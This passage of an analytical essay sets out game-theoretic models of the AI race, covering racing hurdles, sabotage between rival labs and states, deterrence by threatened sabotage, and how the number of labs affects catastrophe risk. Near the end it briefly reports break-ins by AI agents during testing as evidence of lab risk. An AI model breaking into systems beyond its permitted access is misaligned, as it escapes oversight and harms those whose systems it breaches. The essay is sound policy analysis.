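H is the average of the labs' hazards, because they share the danger. The second factor is ordinary discounting, where r is now the monthly interest rate rather than Tullock's exponent. If the labs survive, each keeps a business worth B and the winner also gets a commercial prize, Π, so Π is the prize spread.

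The chance of winning, p, has the difference form, with arrival dates in place of efforts:

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / (e^(−κT_1) + … + e^(−κT_N))

The decisiveness, κ, measures how much a head start counts, with each month of lead multiplying a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan's value is 0.075, so a month's lead multiplies the odds by 1.08 and a year's lead by about 2.5. A lab that arrives a year before two equally fast rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together. If every lab arrives a month earlier, each lab's chance of winning stays the same.

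If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a lab six months ahead of its rival on that curve has twice as much. Its odds improve by a factor of 1.57, which is what Tullock's ratio form gives when r is about 0.65. By that measure, the race is less decisive than a lottery in which each unit of compute counts as one ticket.

To find the equilibrium, suppose N labs are moving at the same pace and one considers arriving a month sooner. Its payoff would rise by a fraction r because it would be discounted less. Its chance of winning would also rise by κ(N − 1)/N², which would raise its payoff by a further fraction κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize as a share of everything at stake in the industry.

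The cost is the extra hazard. Call the hazard that one month of delay would remove if every lab delayed the value of a month. A single lab's delay removes only one Nth of it, so the lab is indifferent when

value of a month / N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiply both sides by N, and a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls this the racing hurdle. A common rule that set one pace for every lab would remove the whole hazard, and since it wouldn't change anyone's odds, the prize would drop out. The hurdle would then be just r. (Gan's common rule maximises the labs' combined payoff and leaves out the harm to everyone else.)

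The main example has three labs, with r at 0.25 percent a month and π at one half. The racing hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The racing labs use half their compute for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06 percent of their compute for capability research, finish in 69 months and face a 6 percent risk. If the rule may delay the finish by no more than a year, the lowest achievable risk is 47 percent.

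### What κ can and cannot explain

When Gan halves κ, the labs put 8 percent of their compute into capability research, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. When he doubles κ instead, the risk rises only to 81 percent, because the labs reserve 5 percent of their compute for safety and reach the 95 percent limit on research. So in Gan's scenario, if κ could be half or double his original value, the risk varies by 32 percentage points.

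Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research and chose the κ that makes this an equilibrium, rather than estimating κ from data. The value of a month at that pace is 8.3 percent. Without the contest the hurdle would be 0.75 percent, so the contest had to account for the remaining 7.5 percentage points. This calculation fixes only the product of κ and π, the prize as a share of the stakes. If π were a quarter instead of half, κ would have to be 0.15, and a year's lead would multiply a lab's odds by 6 instead of 2.5.

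The 18 months and the 75 percent also come from outside the model, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration. They show how much racing a contest could explain if labs behaved as assumed, but they are not evidence that labs behave that way.

The contest is one of two forces that make labs hurry in this model. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality, in which each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one force or both.

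| Three labs | Hurdle, percent a month | Compute spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (racing) | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest from the race lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, which is only 39 percent of the gap. The two effects multiply because a lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three times the weight, relative to the hazard, to every private advantage of speed, including its better odds of winning. The share due to the contest therefore depends on the order of removal, and the average of the two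 figures is 65 percent.

The contest also explains less of the gap when the danger is smaller. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, the contest explains 69 or 20 percent of the gap, depending on the order, and the average falls to 44 percent.

If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes it an equilibrium for labs to spend half their compute on capability research. A shorter takeoff packs the same risk into fewer months, so each month spent with a dangerous system carries more risk, and getting through the period quickly has a safety benefit. With a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month peaks when labs spend 16 percent of their compute on capability research and falls beyond that. A lab whose rivals spend 50 percent would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race as fast as it can.

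This limit is a realistic possibility. Gan reports that the median forecasts for this stretch in the AI Futures Project's own model run from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075 and the takeoff takes nine months, the labs race at the 95 percent ceiling and the risk is 77 percent. A short takeoff therefore undermines Gan's way of choosing κ more than it undermines the prediction of a race.

The method also fails if racing carries less than about a 12 percent risk of catastrophe. Delay then reduces the risk so little that the labs would spend more than half their compute on research even if speed earned no prize. Gan reports that the median estimate in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10 percent, but notes that the risk given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such overall estimates.

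### An accord that leaves speed free

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each company promises to have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

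In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because it doesn't change the number of labs, the interest rate, κ or the size of the prize, which determine the racing hurdle. This result follows from how Gan built the model, so it is not a test of the accord. The model does identify two things the accord lacks, a limit on how fast the companies go and a penalty for breaking a promise.

The audits could still make each lab safer, which Gan represents in two ways. In the first, every lab raises its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

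In the second, safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. The risk would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept their pace, but they speed up and it falls only to 66 percent. In Polborn's race, rivals cancelled a safety improvement completely. Here the labs' extra speed cancels between a quarter and a third of it, so better safety research is worth having even in a race.

A voluntary promise about speed would do little better unless every lab kept it. If one lab slowed to the common rule's pace, its two rivals would cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one from a rule binding all three. A promise by all three would not hold by itself either, because each could gain by speeding up again.

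The model leaves out some ways the accord might matter. An auditor who found a serious problem might persuade a board to delay a project, which would change the pace directly. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord's text suggests governments may later write its steps into law. Gan points out that a law containing only the four layers would still let each lab set its own pace.

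If every lab in Gan's model published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace, as they do under a common rule. None could get ahead, so κ would no longer matter. Each lab's research would also move everyone along the same path, so each would count all the hazard it added. In practice, a lab that releases its findings six months late keeps a six-month lead, and it may never release some of its work. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

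## When the effect of sabotage is unknown

A lab can also improve its odds by sabotage, and its gain depends on the sabotage technology. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013), an overview of contest models with sabotage, describes three such technologies. Sabotage can make the victim's effort less effective, raise the victim's cost of effort, or make the prize worth less to the victim.

A later survey with the same main title, by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), finds broad agreement that saboteurs usually target their ablest rival, that the prospect of sabotage lowers productive effort, and that a more valuable prize brings more sabotage. Most of this work is about employees competing for promotion, where a manager has some idea what sabotage does. For AI, the effect of sabotage is mostly guesswork, and each of these conclusions can change depending on what that effect is.

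### Two labs with a budget of 9

Suppose two equal labs each have a budget of 9 to divide between their own work, x, and sabotage, s. In the first version, sabotage divides the rival's effort by 1 + s, and the odds follow the ratio form with r = 1. The odds of lab 1 against lab 2 are then

x_1 / (1 + s_2) to x_2 / (1 + s_1), which equals x_1(1 + s_1) to x_2(1 + s_2)

Lab 1 should therefore maximize x_1(1 + s_1), whatever lab 2 does. With a budget of 9, it does best to spend 5 on its own work and 4 on sabotage, which gives 5 × 5 = 25, compared with 9 if it does no sabotage. If both labs do this, sabotage reduces each lab's 5 units of work to the equivalent of 1, and each still wins half the time. If only one lab gave up sabotage, it would win 26 percent of the time.

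In the second version, each unit of sabotage subtracts d units from the rival's effort, and the odds follow the difference form. A unit spent on a lab's own work widens the gap in its favour by 1, and a unit spent on sabotage widens it by d. The whole budget therefore goes to whichever is larger. At d = 0.9 both labs spend all 9 on their own work, and at d = 1.1 they spend all 9 on sabotage. (They would then be attacking work that neither has done, so the extreme result is not to be taken literally.)

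In the first version, spending on sabotage depends much less on how strong sabotage is. If sabotage divides the rival's effort by 1 + ds, each lab spends 4.5 − 1/(2d) on it, which is 3.9 at d = 0.9 and 4.0 at d = 1.1. This spending never exceeds half the budget, however large d is. A 20 percent error in measuring d would barely change the prediction if the first version were known to be right, but could reverse it under the second.

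The labs may not know d either. Suppose sabotage is equally likely to do nothing (d = 0) or to work well (d = 3), an average of 1.5. In the ratio contest, each lab spends 2.8 on sabotage, compared with 4.2 if it knew d was 1.5. The first units do most of the damage if sabotage works, and every unit is wasted if it doesn't, so uncertainty makes a lab spend less on it. In the difference contest, both labs still spend all 9 on sabotage despite this uncertainty.

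Even there, a long shot justifies much less sabotage than its average effect suggests. Suppose sabotage has a one in ten chance of removing 20 units of effort for every unit spent, and otherwise does nothing. Its average effect is 2, which would justify spending the whole budget if the effect were certain. But at k = 1, a lab facing a rival that does no sabotage should spend only about 0.1 on it. That is enough to give the lab an 87 percent chance of winning if the sabotage works, and anything more would be wasted in the nine cases out of ten when it doesn't.

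### What a bigger prize does

With a fixed budget, the value of the prize makes no difference. But labs and governments can usually raise more money when more is at stake, and models that let them choose how much to spend differ on where the extra money goes.

In *Nice guys don't always finish last*, Klunover (2020) models sabotage as subtracting from the rival's effort. Each rival increases its effort until the last unit adds 1 to its expected winnings, which is what the unit costs. When two rivals compete for the same prize, any expected winnings one loses go to the other, so destroying that last unit is worth 1 to the attacker. Each rival therefore adds sabotage until another unit would cost more than 1, whatever the prize is worth. In one of Klunover's examples, s units of sabotage cost s³/12, so each rival stops at 2 units.

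A victim of sabotage works harder to make up the loss. With a prize of 100 and r = 1, each rival puts in 27 units of effort instead of 25, loses 2 to sabotage, and is left with the original 25. This rise in productive effort is contrary to the usual finding.

In equilibrium, the victim fully offsets the damage, so the saboteur gains nothing from sabotage but still has an incentive to try it. A rival known to refuse on principle saves the resources that sabotage would use. In Klunover's tournament with two saboteurs and two refusers, each saboteur first meets a refuser, and the winners meet in a final. Refusers value a place in the final slightly more, so they try harder to reach it. With a prize of 80, one of the refusers wins the tournament 53 percent of the time.

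Amegashie describes a model with nearly the opposite result. The rivals first choose how much to raise each other's costs, and then compete in Tullock's contest with those costs. Once the prize passes a certain size, all extra spending goes to sabotage and productive effort stops growing.

A simple version shows why. Each unit of effort costs 1 at first, and each unit of sabotage costs 1 and raises the rival's unit cost of effort by 1. At r = 1, a rival with unit cost c facing one with unit cost c' expects to gain V · (c' / (c + c'))² from the second stage. Two identical rivals then each choose s units of sabotage, where 1 + s = V/4. The table compares this version with Klunover's.

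| Prize | Effort with no sabotage possible | Effort, if sabotage subtracts | Sabotage, if it subtracts | Effort, if sabotage raises costs | Sabotage, if it raises costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 27 | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| 200 | 50 | 52 | 2 | 1 | 49 |

In the last two columns, a rival competing for a prize of 100 spends 24 on sabotage and 25 on a single unit of effort. It expects to win 50, so its expected profit is 1.

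A government that cuts a rival off from advanced chips is probably closer to raising the rival's costs, and an attack that ruins a finished piece of work is probably closer to subtraction. If so, rising estimates of what AGI is worth would lead to much more of the first kind of sabotage and little more of the second. But the subtraction result also requires that the victim can anticipate the damage and buy more effort to make up for it. A lab that has already committed all its chips can't do that, like the labs with a budget of 9.

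### What a third rival changes

Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, argued that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. A lab's own work improves its odds against every rival, while sabotage improves them only against the victim and benefits every other rival equally.

If a third lab with a budget of 9 joins the ratio contest, and attacks on the same victim add up, each lab spends 6.7 on its own work and 2.3 on sabotage, split evenly between the other two. With two labs, each spent 5 on its own work and 4 on sabotage. With n labs, each lab's total spending on sabotage is (10 − n)/n, which falls to 1 with five labs and to zero with ten.

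In the difference contest, adding a third lab raises the threshold for sabotage from d = 1 to d = 2. At d = 1.5, two labs would spend everything on sabotage, but with three, each does best to spend everything on its own work if the others do the same. The threshold rises because an attack on one rival also helps the other. If one attack weakens all of a lab's rivals, for example by disrupting a supplier they share, no bystander gains from it and the threshold stays at 1 however many labs there are.

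Konrad's argument suggests that two rival states should be more tempted to use sabotage than half a dozen companies selling similar products. It also assumes that the rivals know how many of them there are, which they wouldn't if one were a secret government project. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, finds that performance, meaning effort after the damage from sabotage, can be higher when the number of rivals stays hidden.

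With three or more rivals, a saboteur also has to choose a victim. Chowdhury and Gürtler use a simple case to explain why saboteurs usually target the rival they expect to do best. If only the best performer wins, and a contestant believes one rival will beat all the others, weakening anyone but that rival achieves nothing.

In Tullock's contest any rival might win, so the best target depends on the sabotage technology. Suppose three labs put in 6, 3 and 3 units of effort, so their chances of winning are 50, 25 and 25 percent at r = 1. If one of the weaker labs can halve a rival's effort, attacking the leader raises the attacker's chance to 33 percent, while attacking the other weak lab raises it only to 29 percent. Attacking the leader also raises the other weak lab's chance to 33 percent, which is Konrad's free benefit. If an attack instead removes 1.5 units from either rival, both choices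 give the attacker 29 percent, so it has no reason to prefer attacking the leader.

*Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* (2024) likewise finds that the more productive of two players doesn't necessarily suffer more attacks, and that sabotage can be more intense when the two are close in productivity. The number of prizes also affects who is attacked. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, if everyone except the last-placed contestant wins something, contestants attack the weakest to avoid coming last themselves. A market with room for four AI companies out of five might look like that.

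*Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models a knockout contest in which players can sabotage a potential opponent by helping the weaker side in the other semi-final. A finalist who values the prize at 100 expects to gain 20 against an opponent who values it at 80, and 60 against one who values it at 40. The ablest player is therefore willing to spend effort on sabotage to meet a weaker opponent in the final, and in one equilibrium no other player sabotages.

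### Sabotage when winning can be a catastrophe

In these models, sabotage wastes resources but never endangers anyone outside the contest. When there is a shared hazard, sabotage has a second effect, which can be good or bad.

In the earlier example of two labs, the chance of catastrophe was 5 percent if lab A won and 40 percent if lab B won, so the total risk was 22.5 percent when each lab was equally likely to win. If A's sabotage halves B's strength, A wins two times in three and the risk falls to 16.7 percent. If B's sabotage halves A's strength instead, the risk rises to 28.3 percent.

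A's sabotage can also backfire, raising the total risk if B makes up for the damage by cutting safety and B's own chance of causing a catastrophe rises above 57.5 percent. If a system can cause a catastrophe before anyone wins, A has to make B's system less dangerous or stop B from building it, because changing who is likely to win doesn't help.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model doesn't include sabotage, but it shows how strong the backlash could be. When everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.5 means a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. If the follower could lower the leader's capability before the teams chose their safety levels, cutting its lead from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the risk to 80 percent. Removing the whole lead would leave two equal teams that abandon safety altogether. The risk would fall below 50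 percent only if the sabotage put the follower more than 0.5 ahead. So in this model, slowing the leader a little is worse than leaving it alone, even if the follower is just as careful.

Few published models could be used to weigh these effects. The economic literature on sabotage does not model catastrophe. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that every model of sabotage they surveyed fixes the total probability that someone wins the prize, so sabotage can neither save nor destroy the prize. But they also note that sabotage can be good for society when effort is wasteful, as in lobbying, because it discourages the effort. If racing creates the danger, the same reasoning is an argument for sabotaging a reckless lab.

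*Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) comes closer. Two groups compete for a prize that is bad for some members of the group that wins it, and those members may sabotage their own side. If they dislike the prize enough and their sabotage is effective enough, every equilibrium in which players don't randomize includes sabotage. This could describe employees who think their company shouldn't win, but in the model the prize can harm only members of the winning group.

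Most models of AI races include a shared danger but no sabotage. This is true of the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn, Emery-Xu and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Gan, and of the RAND game in which two countries choose whether to accelerate. Sytsma's simulation lets the follower slow the leader down but leaves out loss of control.

### Mutual sabotage between two states

A newer RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), includes both. It models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

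Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough. Each makes the rivalry less stable. A final extension adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on preventing that spread.

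Whether a shared risk restores cooperation depends on how sabotage changes that risk. In a prisoner's dilemma with made-up payoffs, each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Sabotage therefore raises a country's payoff by 1 whatever the other does. Suppose each act of sabotage also makes a catastrophe more likely, which lowers each country's expected payoff by 1.5. Sabotage then lowers a country's own expected payoff by 0.5 whatever the other does, so neither sabotages.

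But suppose sabotage delays a dangerous project and spares each country an expected loss of 0.5. The gain from sabotage rises to 1.5, so the shared risk makes cooperation harder. A danger that is the same whatever the countries do would cancel out, as it did in Tan's argument about deployment. Agreeing that AGI is dangerous therefore isn't enough to help governments cooperate. They would also have to believe that attacking each other's projects makes it more dangerous.

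### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known proposal for using sabotage treats it as a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state's aggressive bid for unilateral dominance in AI is met with preventive sabotage by its rivals. The paper compares this to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

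The comparison puts a heavy burden on the sabotage technology. Suppose a successful bid for dominance would gain a state G, and sabotage would stop the bid with probability q and leave the state D worse off than if it had never tried. The threat deters the state if

q > G / (G + D)

If G, the value of dominance, is 100 and D, the damage to the victim, is 20, sabotage has to work more than 83 percent of the time to deter a state. If G is 1,000, it has to work more than 98 percent of the time. Nuclear retaliation can deter without being reliable because it is so destructive. With G at 100 and D at 1,000, a 10 percent chance of retaliation is enough. Sabotage of a computing project destroys little more than the project, so it has to be close to certain to work, and the required probability rises with what a state expects to gain from superintelligence.

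The damage also has to last. If sabotage sets a project back by only a few months, the state can try again, so the attacker must be able to repeat the attack against a victim that now expects it. The weaker side must be able to hit the stronger one, because the state bidding for dominance is likely to be ahead. The attack must be worth making. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival became dominant, and sabotage has an even chance of preventing that, so the attack gains the state 50 on average. If the attack carried a 30 percent chance of a war in which the attacker lost 200, the expected loss from war would be 60. That exceeds the gain, so the rival would have reason to doubt the threat.

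Finally, both sides must roughly agree on q. At G = 100 and D = 20, a leader that puts q at 50 percent makes its bid, and a follower that puts it at 90 percent may well attack, carrying out the sabotage that the threat was supposed to prevent. The follower could correct the leader's estimate by demonstrating its ability to sabotage, but the leader could then repair the weakness this exposed.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, calls MAIM a useful and thought-provoking idea but argues that its basic threat isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. In the terms used here, q is too low at any level of force a government would be willing to use. A threat to use nuclear weapons would raise both q and D, but it would also raise the attacker's own cost enormously, so it might not be believable either.

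A government that takes this view has less reason to leave its own AI projects exposed. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would protect the United States from sabotage, and by lowering the q that its rivals face, it would also weaken their power to deter the United States. MAIM requires each side to remain vulnerable, but a state that doubts the other's restraint has a strong reason to make itself less vulnerable.

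## Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous

A developer gains less from sabotaging a rival when there are more competitors, because the others benefit too. Models of the race differ on whether more competitors also make developers more careful. Governments have some influence over the number of competitors, since they can allow or block mergers, fund new entrants or start their own AI projects. The table gives the risk of catastrophe in three models as the number of rivals grows.

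| Model | Two rivals | Three rivals | Five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues (no team knows any capability, μ = 1, e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Gan (main example) | 53% | 75% | 81% |
| Polborn (π = 0.1, α = 3) | 6.7% | 6.1% | 4.5% |

The models measure danger on different scales, so only the direction of the effect is comparable. The first two rows imply that a government should want labs to merge, while the third implies that it should welcome new ones.

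### When only the winner's safety counts

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are, but it harms the team only when that team would have won anyway. That happens half the time with two teams and one time in five with five. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful when there are five, and the safety level falls from 0.5 with two teams to 0.2 with five.

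If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its lead over the second-best team averages μ/(n + 1), so at μ = 1 it shrinks from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five. If e = 1 as well, this raises the risk of catastrophe from 67 to 83 percent.

Close races are dangerous here whatever the number of teams. The economist Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, would like all the leading labs to finish roughly tied, which would keep the market highly competitive. He also describes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as each believing that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, which amounts to high enmity. A near tie between such teams is about the worst case in this version of the race. Cowen could still be right, because the model leaves out any harm from one company becoming too powerful.

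Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5, a team takes full precautions once its capability reaches 1.5 if there are two teams, or 3 if there are five. A team of a given strength therefore takes fewer precautions in the larger field, but the best of five teams is also likely to be stronger than the best of two.

At μ = 3 the first effect dominates, and five teams are more dangerous than two. With five teams, nobody reaches the threshold of 3, and the winner's risk averages one sixth, or 17 percent. With two teams, the threshold is 1.5, and the better team falls short of it a quarter of the time. Its risk then averages a third, so the overall risk is 8 percent. At μ = 4, two teams are slightly more dangerous than five. The best of five teams falls short of its threshold 24 percent of the time, and the better of two falls short 14 percent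 of the time. The average risk when they fall short is still one sixth for five teams and one third for two, so the overall risk is 4.0 percent for five teams and 4.7 percent for two.

The order reverses at a μ of about 3.8, where the risk is already low. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful step. Splitting a team would help only in rare conditions, and only if the new teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other.

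### Why two can be the worst number

In Polborn's model, the least restrained rival sets the risk for everyone. With N rivals who all value winning at π, and a risk F that grows in proportion to how far they loosen their restraints, the safest equilibrium satisfies

F / (1 − F) = απ(N − 1) / (N² + Nπ)

The right-hand side falls as N grows, provided π is no more than 1. Suppose α is 3 and one competitor loosens its restraints by 1 percent. Its chance of winning rises by 0.75 percentage points against one rival but by only 0.48 points against four, because a small gain in strength is less likely to decide a contest among many. What it stands to lose hardly changes. Its life is worth the same however many rivals there are (in Polborn's words, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die"), and the expected share of the prize it would also lose is small anyway.

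A complete merger is the safest outcome, because a single developer has nobody to beat and so no reason to run any risk. But merging five labs into two raises the risk from 4.5 to 6.7 percent. If every American lab merged into one national project and every Chinese lab into another, the world would have two developers, the number Polborn considers most dangerous.

At π = 1, a rival would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe, a gamble Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse. The worst number of rivals depends on π and is larger when they are more reckless. It is roughly 1 + √(1 + π), which is four when π is 8.

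Who the newcomer is can also matter more than how many rivals there are. If a sixth lab joins the five with the same π of 0.1, the risk falls from 4.5 to 3.9 percent. If its π is 0.3, the risk rises to 10.6 percent, because all six end up as reckless as the newcomer. Some developers' safety frameworks already allow something like this copying, letting them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*.

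### Changing the rule reverses the result

Polborn's surprising result depends on whose technology can cause the catastrophe. The table varies that rule and keeps the rest of the model fixed. It uses α = 1 because at α = 3 the third rule leaves no equilibrium in which all rivals choose the same level for certain. Each would do better to withdraw and remove its own contribution to the danger.

| Whose technology can cause the catastrophe | Two rivals | Five rivals |
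|---|---|---|
| The least restrained rival's | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| The winner's | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Any rival's, independently | 4.6% | 7.5% |

Under the winner's rule, each rival is more careless when there are five than when there are two, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race. Under the third rule, each rival is more careful when there are five, with a 1.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 2.3 percent, but the combined risk is still higher because there are more rivals.

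*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a forum post, also uses the winner's rule. A reply to it points out that if a loser's misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe too, and the risk is high enough, each side does best to pause regardless of what the other does.

The value of surviving without the prize matters as well. If a catastrophe cost Polborn's rivals only their share of the prize, the formula would become

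F / (1 − F) = α(N − 1) / N

At α = 1 the risk would then rise from 33 percent with two rivals to 44 percent with five, because each rival has only its share of the prize to lose, and a fifth is less than a half. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also assumes that a disaster reduces all profits to zero and does nothing worse. Its leading example divides profits by a logistic formula, in which the percentage gain from moving slightly ahead also grows with (N − 1)/N, so the limit on how far firms push the technology rises with the number of firms. Whether Polborn's result applies to companies depends on whether their managers treat extinction as death or as bankruptcy.

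### Dividing a fixed pool

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Polborn's earlier paper. In the earlier model, firms gave up nothing by loosening restraints. In the new one, they divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

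They also identify a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, even for the firm that achieves it, yet firms still race.

A much cruder model that ignores timing shows how this can happen. The firms in an industry split 2 units of resources equally. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the probability that the winner's AGI is safe equals the number of units the winner spent on safety. Safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to every firm. In equilibrium, each of n firms spends 4/(3n − 1) on safety and the rest on speed.

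| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Risk of catastrophe | Value of AGI to the firm that builds it | Value to a firm if a rival builds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 0 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 27% | 64% | −0.27 | −0.64 |
| 5 | 29% | 71% | −0.43 | −0.71 |

The critical number of firms here is three. With four firms, all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out while the others carried on would face the same danger with no chance of the prize, so it stays in. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda giving the same explanation. Tan describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition makes firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. Tan proposes making developers legally liable, which does not require reducing the number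 of firms.

Most of the extra risk in the crude race comes from duplicated safety work, since the share spent on speed rises only from 20 to 29 percent. Each firm has to make its own system safe on a smaller budget, even though the four firms together spend 1.45 units on safety, more than enough to make one system completely safe.

This suggests that firms could share safety work instead of merging, although each would then be tempted to leave the work to the others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues for joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, and warns that American labs may hold back from collaborating for fear of antitrust scrutiny.

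In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of competitors. They make AGI more dangerous when the field is above the critical size, but can make it safer in a smaller field, because firms use part of them for safety. Limiting computing power could therefore do harm in a small field, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The model also supports adding a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, because it leads private firms to be more cautious.

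Firms caught in such a race may sincerely want rules that bind all of them. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported one such appeal on 9 September 2026. By the following week other labs' leaders had joined in, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The appeals fit the model, but a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals might make the same appeal.

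### Adding labs without dividing anything

Each lab in Gan's model has its own compute, so a new lab takes none from the others, but the race still speeds up. Two labs put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and finish in about 28 months, three put in 50 percent and finish in 18, and four reach the 95 percent ceiling and finish in under 15. Adding a fifth lab changes nothing because the others are already at the ceiling.

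A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the hazard by enough. The required cut, called the racing hurdle, rises from 5.0 percent a month with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. It rises because, with each added competitor, a lab counts a smaller share of the danger it adds and has one more rival to take the prize from.

These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. That isolates the effect of rivalry, but it also implies that adding a fourth lab makes the other three less dangerous. Gan therefore also tries a version in which each lab carries a fixed hazard, equal to its share in the three-lab race. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Beyond three labs, the prize's shrinking share of everything at stake outweighs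 the effect of the extra rival.

So each lab would move at the same pace in a race of five as in a race of two, and more slowly than in a race of three. Five labs would still create two and a half times as much total hazard as two. In Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, each added lab raises the risk of catastrophe.

The number of labs also affects whether restraint spreads. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model with N labs, a small act of restraint slows rivals only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of the business each lab keeps. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With four, the prize must be more than eight times that value, and with five, more than fifteen times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

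### Which assumptions fit the industry

Whether competitors share a fixed pool of resources or add to it depends on the policy. A merger combines the chips and staff of existing labs, so the fixed pool describes it better. A new entrant with fresh money is closer to Gan's case in the long run, but for a year or two it would mostly be bidding for chips that other labs would have bought.

The break-ins by AI agents during testing in 2026 support the assumption that every lab adds some risk. Under that assumption, having more labs increases the danger in both Polborn's and Gan's models, even when each lab becomes more careful.

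An extra lab adds less risk if it tends to fail in the same way as the others. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that similar technology makes firms more likely to deploy too early. They also find an opposite problem, in which too few firms enter because each waits to learn from a rival's experience.

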